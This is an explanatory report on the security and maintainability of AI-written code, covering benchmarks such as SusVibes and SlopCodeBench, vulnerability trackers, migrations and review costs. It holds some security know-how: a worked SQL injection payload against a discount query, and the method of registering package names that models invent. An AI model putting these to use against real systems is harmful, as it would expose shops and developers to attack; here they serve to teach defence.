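AI tools often write insecure code when a task carries a security risk that nobody mentions, and even the best agents do so in most benchmark tasks of this kind. That doesn't show that AI-written code has more holes than human code, because researchers usually build these benchmarks from tasks that people also got wrong. In open-source projects, agents' pull requests contained risky patterns less often than people's (2.9% against 4.6% in Kraishan's data). But AI also adds a lot of code, so the total number of holes can grow even if each line is as safe as before.

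### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and CVEs

A weakness is a type of mistake, such as trusting whatever a visitor types into a form. A vulnerability is a mistake in a particular program that an attacker can exploit. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a numbered list of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities found in real products.

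SQL injection, number 89 on the CWE list, shows how small such a mistake can be. SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to databases. Suppose the online shop looks up a customer's discount code like this:

```python
query = "SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If a customer types SAVE10, the database finds that code and returns the discount. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark closes the text early and the database receives this:

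```sql
SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the attacker gets a discount without having a code. Similar inputs can read other tables, such as the one with customers' addresses. The repair takes one line:

```python
db.execute("SELECT percent FROM discounts WHERE code = ?", (code,))
```

The database now treats whatever replaces the question mark as plain text. Both versions pass a test that enters SAVE10, so a developer who checks only that the feature works won't notice the difference.

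A tool that searches for the first pattern would flag it everywhere, even in an internal script that only looks up codes from a fixed list, where an attacker could not exploit it. Such tools can also flag code that doesn't contain the pattern. An early version of Kraishan's detector misclassified ordinary import statements as unsafe file access, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until he corrected it.

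Static tools also miss many flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on Copilot's code in which one static tool found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver, a program that searches for an input that triggers the fault, to prove that flaws were real. Six industry tools combined missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. Newer benchmarks therefore attack the running program, which gives few false alarms but detects only the holes the researchers wrote attacks for.

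### The 40% figure and the early experiments

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which known security weaknesses were likely, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. That figure applies only to scenarios chosen for their risk, though people still quote it as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. Most code in most programs never handles passwords or untrusted input.

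Two early experiments tested whether AI assistants lead people to write less secure code, and their results differed. Perry and colleagues found that, among 47 participants, those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Students with an assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The results may differ because Perry's tasks dealt directly with security, including encryption, while Sandoval's involved an ordinary data structure. Both experiments used models that are now many generations old.

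### Has security stalled?

The security company Veracode says AI-written code does have more security holes. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 56% on its coding tasks, up from 55% in the first edition a year earlier. The code almost always compiles. The best model on Veracode's July leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks.

Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% of those on choosing encryption methods. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The same models would therefore have a higher average on a test with a larger share of SQL injection tasks.

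Veracode's overall average of 56% is also inconsistent with the report's press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which gives averages of 51% for models specialised for coding and 52% for general-purpose models. The figures must cover different sets of models. An average over more than 100 models from several rounds of testing is also a poor guide to the few that developers now use. Veracode sells tools that find and fix these flaws. It also tested the models without the tools or review that an agent would have.

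Santos de Moura and colleagues followed the same model families over time, which is a better way to measure progress. They tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions of each, on 119 small tasks in five programming languages. Each model attempted every task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers ran both ordinary tests and attacks on these programs.

In every model family, the newest version wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first version did. The gap between how often code worked and how often it was also secure generally narrowed, but no family closed it. Google's newest flagship model in the study did not narrow it significantly when given one attempt per task. Some of the newest models from Google and OpenAI also got worse at avoiding memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled. Upgrading to a newer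 model can therefore make a team's code safer overall but introduce kinds of security holes that the old model handled better.

### Code that works and fails the attack

Tests on single functions are a poor guide to what agents do in a whole project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to real Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing what the software should do and accepting the AI's code with little review. Each of the 186 tasks uses a feature that a person once wrote with a security flaw, which was later repaired. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran the project's ordinary tests along with tests for the flaw. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code in 57% of tasks and secure code in 11.8%.

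The security company Endor Labs has extended this benchmark and run it on newer agents. In its version, the company tells agents to follow security best practices but not that the task involves a known flaw. The table combines figures from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
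|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of working solutions rose by 32 percentage points and the share of secure ones by 30. Security has improved about as fast as correctness on this benchmark, from a much lower start. Haynes describes the rise from about 30% to about 42% in the last column as a step change that came with the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but Opus 5 had already reached 44%, so the improvement came a little earlier.

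The flaws and their repairs are public, so a model might pass by remembering the repair. Endor Labs looks for such cases and removes them from the scores (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). It confirmed 38 cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra. Compagna gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9% and Haynes gives 37.4%, a difference of one task.

Agents do worse on a harder benchmark whose tasks never mention security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has to fill in a function in one task, write whole files in another, and rebuild a larger part of the project in a third. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%.

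A model can appear careful and still miss a security hole. In one attempt, Kimi K3 had to write the part of a Java program that imports uploaded archives. It read 11 related files, wrote a 207-line class, and built its own tests, which led it to find and fix a problem with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden ordinary tests but failed all four security tests. It read the uploaded data with a function that creates whatever kinds of object the file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. Two other models used the safe version of the same function.

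Agents did best on protections that were local to the code they were working on. They secured 34% of the tasks involving memory errors, where the defence is often a simple check that an index is within range. Across all six agents, the success rate was only 0.7% when the defence depended on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may reveal. For example, a developer who knows the shop's customers would know that a refund page shouldn't show someone else's address, even though the specification doesn't include that rule.

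Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the combined scores of three of the four models tested by 15 to 21 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 46.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one point. *Broken by Default* found a smaller effect, with security instructions reducing the average rate of vulnerable code by four points. Adding a reminder takes so little effort that every team should do it, but most of these tasks still end up without a secure solution.

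None of these benchmarks shows that people would do better. SusVibes includes only tasks where a person's first version had a security hole, so the original developers would score zero. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also starts from real vulnerabilities and favours complicated ones. Wu and colleagues found that some models reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. A fair comparison would need people and agents to write the same new features, with reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written the code.

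### Old holes as templates for new ones

A coding agent that reads a project before changing it can copy the project's insecure practices. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) by giving agents identical tasks and varying only the security of the surrounding code.

In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications. Compared with when the folder held no other applications, the share that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when it held applications with security holes, and 4.4 points higher when it held secure ones. The agents did not need to read the other applications' code.

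The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where agents had to fill in a missing piece of code. The researchers altered similar code elsewhere in the project so that it either included or lacked the relevant safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The gap is probably smaller in typical projects, because the researchers chose tasks for which similar code existed and checked only that the project built and that one known attack failed.

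Telling agents to follow the project's existing style made the problem worse in both experiments, and such instructions are common in the guidance files that teams write for their agents. Warning the agents not to copy bugs helped only partly.

An unsafe database query in the shop's discount feature could therefore reappear in refunds, invoices and loyalty points as agents add those features. Technical debt usually makes later work slower, but a security hole that agents copy also adds to the principal, because someone eventually has to repair every copy. Repairing old holes is therefore more worthwhile when agents write the new code.

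### Tracing CVEs back to an AI

Liu and colleagues found that AI commits in public projects introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed, which shows that holes accumulate. But those problems are scanner warnings, and confirmed vulnerabilities are better evidence. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, linked 78 confirmed vulnerabilities to AI-written code between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical.

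The tracker starts from a published security advisory and the commit that fixed the flaw. According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the tracker then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. It checks that commit for more than 15 kinds of AI signature, such as a tool's email address, and language models verify the results.

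Tracing a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it can go wrong in several ways. If the shop's repair adds a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace, only the lines around the gap. If an agent had reformatted a person's unsafe query, git blame would point to the agent. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that automatic tracing tools struggle to find the right commit, and that using AI agents for the tracing reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

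The tracker probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes, because most AI-written code carries no signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, told The Register that its count was a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. OpenClaw appears to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm AI's involvement in only about 20 cases.

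Dividing the 78 cases by the 46,831 advisories that the tracker scanned therefore doesn't give a useful percentage. Only 24% of those advisories came with a fix to trace, and many of the rest may involve AI code with no AI signature. Comparing AI code with human code would also require knowing how much of the new code in the affected projects was AI-written, which nobody knows.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More signed AI code or more people searching for flaws would produce such a rise. A single popular project can also affect the total. In late March, five of the ten newest entries on the tracker were in OpenClaw.

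Another of those ten flaws was in pdfme, whose huge pull request from Devin lasted so well in Rahman and colleagues' data. The flaw let a small compressed file expand until the program ran out of memory. The tracker attributes this flaw to Devin too, though it may not come from the same pull request.

### Apps without a programmer, packages that don't exist

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its founder said AI had written all its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on an account's behalf, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The site's pages queried the database directly with a key visible to every visitor. This is safe only if the owner sets rules for which records each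 visitor may see, and Moltbook had not set them.

Agents in Wu and colleagues' tests almost never supplied this kind of unstated rule. Everything on the site worked, so a founder who couldn't read the code had no sign of trouble. Programmers also leave databases open by mistake, and nobody has compared how often they and non-programmers do so. But a non-programmer is less likely to know that such rules exist and has no colleague to review the change.

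Invented packages are a risk more specific to language models. A package is reusable code that developers download from a public registry, and models sometimes recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next developer who gets the same suggestion may install it. The 2025 paper *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al.) tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with about 22% for open models. Many of the invented names came up repeatedly, which makes the attack practical.

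Those models date from 2024 or earlier. A current agent that runs an installation command will get an error if the package doesn't exist, and can then look for another. But once an attacker registers the name, the command succeeds and the agent gets no such warning. Teams can protect themselves by allowing only approved packages.

### When attackers and defenders have the same tools

Models are much better at recognising security holes than at avoiding them. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. *Broken by Default* reports a similar rate, 78.7%, for 89 proven flaws. Both figures come from code known to contain a hole, so they don't show how often the models raise false alarms about safe code.

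Having an AI review the code could still remove many holes cheaply. In its run on the Endor Labs benchmark, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, 67 secure and 89 insecure. If a reviewing model caught 70% of the insecure patches and rejected none of the secure ones, 27 insecure patches would remain among 94, and the insecure share would fall from 57% to 29%. This is optimistic, since real reviewers also reject good code.

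Haynes considers the cost without such a filter. The run cost $672 in computing, or about $10 for each secure patch. Finding the 67 secure patches would require checking all 156, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. Endor Labs sells security tools, and the half hour is an assumption, but checking the patches would cost more than generating them across a wide range of values.

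AI also finds flaws in code that people wrote years ago. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Several hundred attempts to turn the vulnerabilities into working attacks, at a cost of about $4,000, succeeded in only two cases, and those attacks worked only with some of the browser's protections switched off.

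That advantage for defenders may have been brief. According to *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*, a post on the developer site DEV, Anthropic said in April that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could both find and exploit flaws in major open-source projects by itself. The security company AISLE replied the same day that smaller and cheaper models could already do much of this. If AISLE is right, limiting access to the strongest models gives defenders less of a head start, because attackers can run the smaller ones themselves.

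Leaving a security hole open becomes more expensive when AI tools make attacks easier. To use invented numbers, suppose a successful attack on the shop's discount page would cost it $200,000, and the chance of one is 1% a year. The expected cost is $2,000 a year. If AI tools let attackers search ten times as many small shops and the chance rises to 10%, the expected cost becomes $20,000 a year, and a repair that takes a developer two days pays for itself within weeks. Software vulnerabilities are already the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, as cited by Veracode.

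Ordinary technical debt costs nothing in code that nobody needs to change, but a security hole there is still dangerous, because an attacker can find it as easily as one in code that people work on often. Once a repair is published, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to locate the hole, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. A company that scans its code regularly and installs updates quickly may well end up safer than it was before AI, while a small app whose builder has moved on faces the same easy attacks without getting any of the repairs.

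## Can AI do the maintenance too?

AI agents can already do a good deal of maintenance cheaply, as long as something other than the code defines what the program should do. They do best at large, repetitive upgrades that a compiler or test suite can check. They do much worse when they extend their own code over many rounds without correction, mainly because they break working features and then build on the faulty code.

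### Why debt might stop mattering

Agents could lower both the principal and the interest on technical debt. When the online shop's rules change, an agent that searches the whole repository might update all four copies of the discount calculation in ten minutes. The interest would then almost disappear, and the team would have little reason to merge the copies. A stronger version of this argument is that code becomes disposable, so when the discount feature gets too tangled, the team can delete it and have an agent write a new one.

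Some experienced programmers already leave part of their maintenance to AI. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes one, Steinberger, who spends about a fifth of the time on refactoring and leaves all the editing to agents, which remove duplicated and dead code, update libraries and split up files. Another, Ronacher, thinks the code is better organised than it would otherwise be because refactoring now takes so little effort, but warns that "You need to know what you do". Liu and colleagues' finding that AI commits remove slightly more code smells than they add is consistent with these accounts.

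The argument holds only if tests or a written specification define correct behaviour, because an agent that restructures code needs a way to notice that it has changed what the code does. It also matters who writes the tests. If an agent misunderstands a refund rule, for example, and writes both the code and the test, the test will pass even though the code is wrong. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes some workflows in which a person writes or reviews the tests, and another in which the agent does everything itself.

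The agent also has to find the relevant code and fit it into its context, the text the model can use at one time. At roughly nine tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a line, a million-line program is about nine million tokens, so the agent has to choose what to read.

Finally, checking the result has to take less time than doing the work by hand. If a reviewer needs two hours to be confident in a ten-minute rewrite, the rewrite takes more than two hours in total. AI reviewers may take over some of that checking.

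### Upgrades across thousands of files

Large migrations, such as moving a company's code to a new library or build system, usually meet these conditions. The old code shows what the new code should do, the edits resemble each other, and a compiler or existing tests catch many of the errors.

Google has published the most detailed numbers on AI maintenance. *SDAD* (2026), a paper about developing software from written specifications, reports that three Google developers carried out 39 migrations over a year. They merged 595 changes containing 93,574 edits. A language model wrote about three quarters of the changes and just under 70% of the edits, and the developers reported that the work took roughly half as long as before. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another project that moved 5,359 files, with more than 149,000 lines, to a new version of the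 testing framework JUnit in three months. Developers committed about 87% of the AI's code unchanged, and human review was the main bottleneck.

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero and Williams, 2026) describes two migrations with about 1,900 and 6,700 candidate repositories. Ordinary software did as much of the work as possible, and the language model only transformed individual files, using context that the pipeline had prepared. Such migrations are worth doing but seldom urgent enough to take priority over new features, so agents may get maintenance done that companies would otherwise keep postponing.

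Companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, and the estimate that Google's migration time halved comes from developers' own reports, not from a comparison group. The volume of merged code is still hard to dismiss, but the results don't carry over to maintenance in general, because a migration has an unusually clear definition of "correct".

### Agents that have to live with their own code

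Most coding benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to deal with its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on extending their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent sees only the new specification and its existing code, and hidden tests check the result. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function at the start has to rewrite most of those functions later.

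The researchers tested 15 models. None solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. The average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first checkpoint to the last. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because later checkpoints start with more code to read.

They also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with more than ten independent paths. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. For example, a program with one 100-line function with 12 paths (complexity 120) and six 16-line helpers with two paths each (total complexity 48) has an erosion of 120/168, or 71%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints by pasting in a nearly identical pair of branches for each new option.

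Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for those projects. The comparison somewhat favours the human projects, because mature projects have had years of tidying and a checkpoint may involve more new work than was done between two sampled commits.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page now includes newer models. A checkpoint counts as fully solved if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The core tests cover only the new behaviour that the specification states directly.

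| Model (effort setting) | Fully solved | Core tests passed | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 9.2% | 57.7% | $2.53 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 72.5% | $7.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |

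Claude Opus now does much better on the core tests at well under half the price. But GPT-6 Astra fully solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, and erosion hasn't consistently improved. Earlier findings about cost are out of date, but the finding that agents struggle to keep a growing program correct has held for several model generations. The full score is very strict, since an error at the second checkpoint can count against every later one, and nobody tells the agent about the bug between checkpoints.

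Models showed the same weakness in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 of them on 98 substantial development goals from seven open-source projects. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how much of the old functionality still does. Models scored over 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. They could keep adding features, but they broke old ones faster than they repaired them. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current agents would probably score higher, although the newer *SlopCodeBench* results suggest that the gap hasn't closed.

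### Messy code or broken features?

These benchmarks can't show whether the trouble arises because the agents' code is hard to build on or because it is wrong, so that later work starts from a broken program. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, designed an experiment to separate these two possible causes.

One study tested five agent systems, including Claude Code, on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The systems ran with either GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each system attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier changes. An attempt succeeded only if the new change worked and all the tests from earlier changes passed.

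| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs of attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agents' earlier code worked, they did about as well with it as with the developers' code. When it didn't, they recovered only 1.9% of the time. That rate is low partly because an old failure counts against the new attempt, but the agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. In one case, Claude Code's first change split its input incorrectly, and its next change reused the faulty logic.

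The tests were hidden from the agents. In an ordinary project, the repository would include tests from earlier changes, and an agent could run them before finishing. A team with good tests should therefore do better than these figures, and a team without them may do about as badly. Most of the changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines, and three rounds leave little time for problems like the shop's duplicated discount code to become a nuisance.

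Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents' code could make later fixes harder even when it passed the existing tests. The researchers deleted functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the tests. The agent then had to fix a real issue, starting from either its own version or the human one. The four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop in success rate was from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7.

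Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the drops. The clearest predictors were differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, which a test suite can easily miss. Patel and colleagues used older models and many larger tasks, which may be why their result is less favourable than Pan's. But in both experiments the trouble came more from what the code did than from how tidy it was. This is better news for teams that can write tests than for those whose programs depend on rules nobody has written down.

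### Refactoring a file of 17,155 lines

Code tidiness may still affect cost. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) reports an experiment by a technologist at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, on an entirely agent-written application of about 150,000 lines. The code that reads and writes the database had grown into a single file of 17,155 lines, full of repeated logic.

Claude Code refactored the file step by step, guided by a plan that the developer had prompted Claude to write. After most steps, a fresh agent made the same small change, adding a way for users to watch items, and the developer then discarded it. Each agent had no memory of earlier attempts, so it couldn't get faster through practice as a person would.

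To make the change, the agent read about 159,564 tokens before the refactoring and 27,360 after it, or 83% less. The total code shrank by only about 3%. The agent read less because the refactoring split the file into 19 smaller ones, which let it find and read just the part it needed. Most of the drop came at the last step of the refactoring. The agent's output didn't shrink, and the change took 454 seconds after the refactoring, up from 342 before it, though a slow build process may have distorted the times.

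At Claude Sonnet 5's price of $3 per million input tokens, the refactoring saves about 40 cents per change. It used at most five million tokens, so if those cost the same on average as the tokens saved, it pays for itself within 38 similar changes. A file that changes often would reach that number quickly. But a developer paid $100 an hour earns 40 cents in about 14 seconds, so a few minutes of extra supervision would cancel the savings from many changes.

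Claude also needed guidance to pick suitable refactorings, and it skipped the most valuable one until the developer noticed after six hours and 40 minutes. The experiment used one application, one test change and one run per step, with token counts estimated from the number of characters. The large final drop is convincing, but the smaller changes along the way could be noise.

Agents seem to refactor better when a tool shows them what to fix. In *SlopCodeBench*, a prompt that warned against bloated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model's share of fully solved checkpoints also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code generally still got worse over time under such prompts. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) instead gave agents automatic measurements of their code while they worked. Across three benchmarks and four models, feedback on complexity significantly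 reduced erosion without affecting how often the code was correct.

### What messy code costs in tokens

An agent's bill is mostly for text it reads, not code it writes. At every step, the surrounding program resends the whole session record to the model, so a long file opened early adds to the bill at each later step, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed. The Thoughtworks estimate counted each file once, so the true saving was probably larger than 40 cents.

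Messy code adds to this reading, though estimates of how much vary. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of six codebases that behaved identically, running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. The agent passed 91.3% of the tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code, which is no real difference. On the clean code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The token saving rose to 10.7% for tasks that spanned several modules, but the agent used fewer tokens on the clean version in only 16 of the 27 main tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, whose tool defined what counted as clean, so the small effect they found is notable. CodeScene's *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* claims that unhealthy code uses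 up to 50% more tokens, but that figure is a maximum, and CodeScene also sells code-quality tools.

Failed attempts cost more. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 successive releases of a coding agent, solved tasks used an average of 258,700 tokens and unsolved ones 697,700. An agent that succeeds with probability p, and tries again until it does, fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds. The expected number of tokens per finished change is therefore:

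258,700 + 697,700 × (1 − p)/p

The largest drop in success rate that Patel and colleagues measured, from 45.2% to 32.0%, can serve as a pessimistic estimate of the effect of inheriting poor code. At 45.2%, a finished change takes about 1.10 million tokens, or $3.31 at $3 per million. At 32.0%, it takes 1.74 million tokens, or $5.22. The extra failures add $1.91. Trivedi and Schmitt found that messy code required 7.6% more reading than clean code, which would add only about 25 cents. These figures price every token as fresh input, ignoring the discount for repeated text and the higher price of output. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens in June 2026, according to CodingFleet. At that price the same token counts would cost $11.05 and $17.41, although a stronger model would also fail less often.

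In this example, the lower success rate means about 0.9 more failed attempts for each success. If a person needs ten minutes to recognise and reject each failure, at $100 an hour, that adds about $15 per success, eight times the extra token cost at Sonnet 5's price. If automated tests reject the failures, that adds almost nothing.

The choice of model can affect the token bill more than the state of the code does. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GLM 5.3 used about 7.1 times as many tokens per successful delivery as Grok 4.6, with a similar completion rate. Prices also fall quickly. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Anthropic's models on 21 tasks in Rails, a web application framework. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs for $146, and its successor, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 58 for $75. Halving the price per run saves far more than the 7% that cleaner code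 saved in Trivedi and Schmitt's trials, so the token bill alone is a weak reason to refactor.

### Replacing code instead of repairing it

The case for disposable code has become stronger with recent models. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), an agent rewrites the live collaboration system of Proof, a document tool that kept crashing after its launch. Two experienced engineers who did the same rewrite scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. The benchmark covers only one system, so it can't show how often such rewrites succeed, but older claims that agents can't manage a large redesign need retesting.

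Other results are less encouraging about the quality of the replacement code. On Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark of demanding engineering tasks, a working solution counts as "tasteful" if it also meets design standards. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 46.5% of the tasks, and 29.1% of all tasks tastefully. GPT-5.5 solved more, 56.8%, but only 15.9% tastefully. About 63% of working solutions from both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were tasteful, so Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by solving more tasks, not by writing better-designed code.

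If the team can replace code whenever it likes, poor design matters less, but missing knowledge becomes a bigger problem. The shop once had to repair its discount feature because using two discount codes together pushed the price below zero. If the developer never added a test or updated the description, the code is the only record that the price must not go below zero. An agent that rewrites the feature from the original description could easily bring the fault back. Old programs contain hundreds of such corrections, along with behaviour that other programs rely on. Security rules are especially easy to lose. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, agents almost never added protections that nobody had written down.

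Each rewrite also leaves the team with code that nobody has read, and Oertel and colleagues showed that people are slower to find faults in such code. A team that regenerates a feature every few months would always be in that position unless agents also handled every later fault.

Replacement therefore makes most sense for parts with a narrow, well-tested boundary, such as a currency converter or a script that produces a weekly report. The shop's checkout could become one of these, but somebody would first have to turn its accumulated rules into tests, which is maintenance work. An agent could draft the tests from the existing code, but it would copy any faults in that code into them, so a person would have to decide which behaviour is intended.

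## Who does the extra work, and who pays for it?

Most of the extra work falls on people who review, repair and maintain code that somebody else produced with AI. Inside a company, the employer eventually pays for that time, although developers often absorb the extra work first. In open-source projects, the work falls on volunteers and a few paid maintainers. When a fault reaches users, they often bear the loss, but two European laws are starting to shift part of it to the companies that sell the software.

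### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without setting limits and logged who used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on those logs and covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

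The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use increased pull requests by 46%. Starting to use the tools added about 12%, and the rest built up with use. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users alike in early 2026, so it may have come from AI that affected everybody, such as automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI.

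The 1.46 estimate is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but heavy users may also be people who would have produced more anyway.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. Age may not be the whole reason, because newer repositories also use more modern technology. Still, the tools helped less with older code, which makes up most of an established company's maintenance.

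### Twice the load for each reviewer

Everything the developers produced still had to go through review. The table compares the company before the order with the end of the study.

| Measure | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | 100 | 310 |
| People who review | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 100 | about 200 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
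| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
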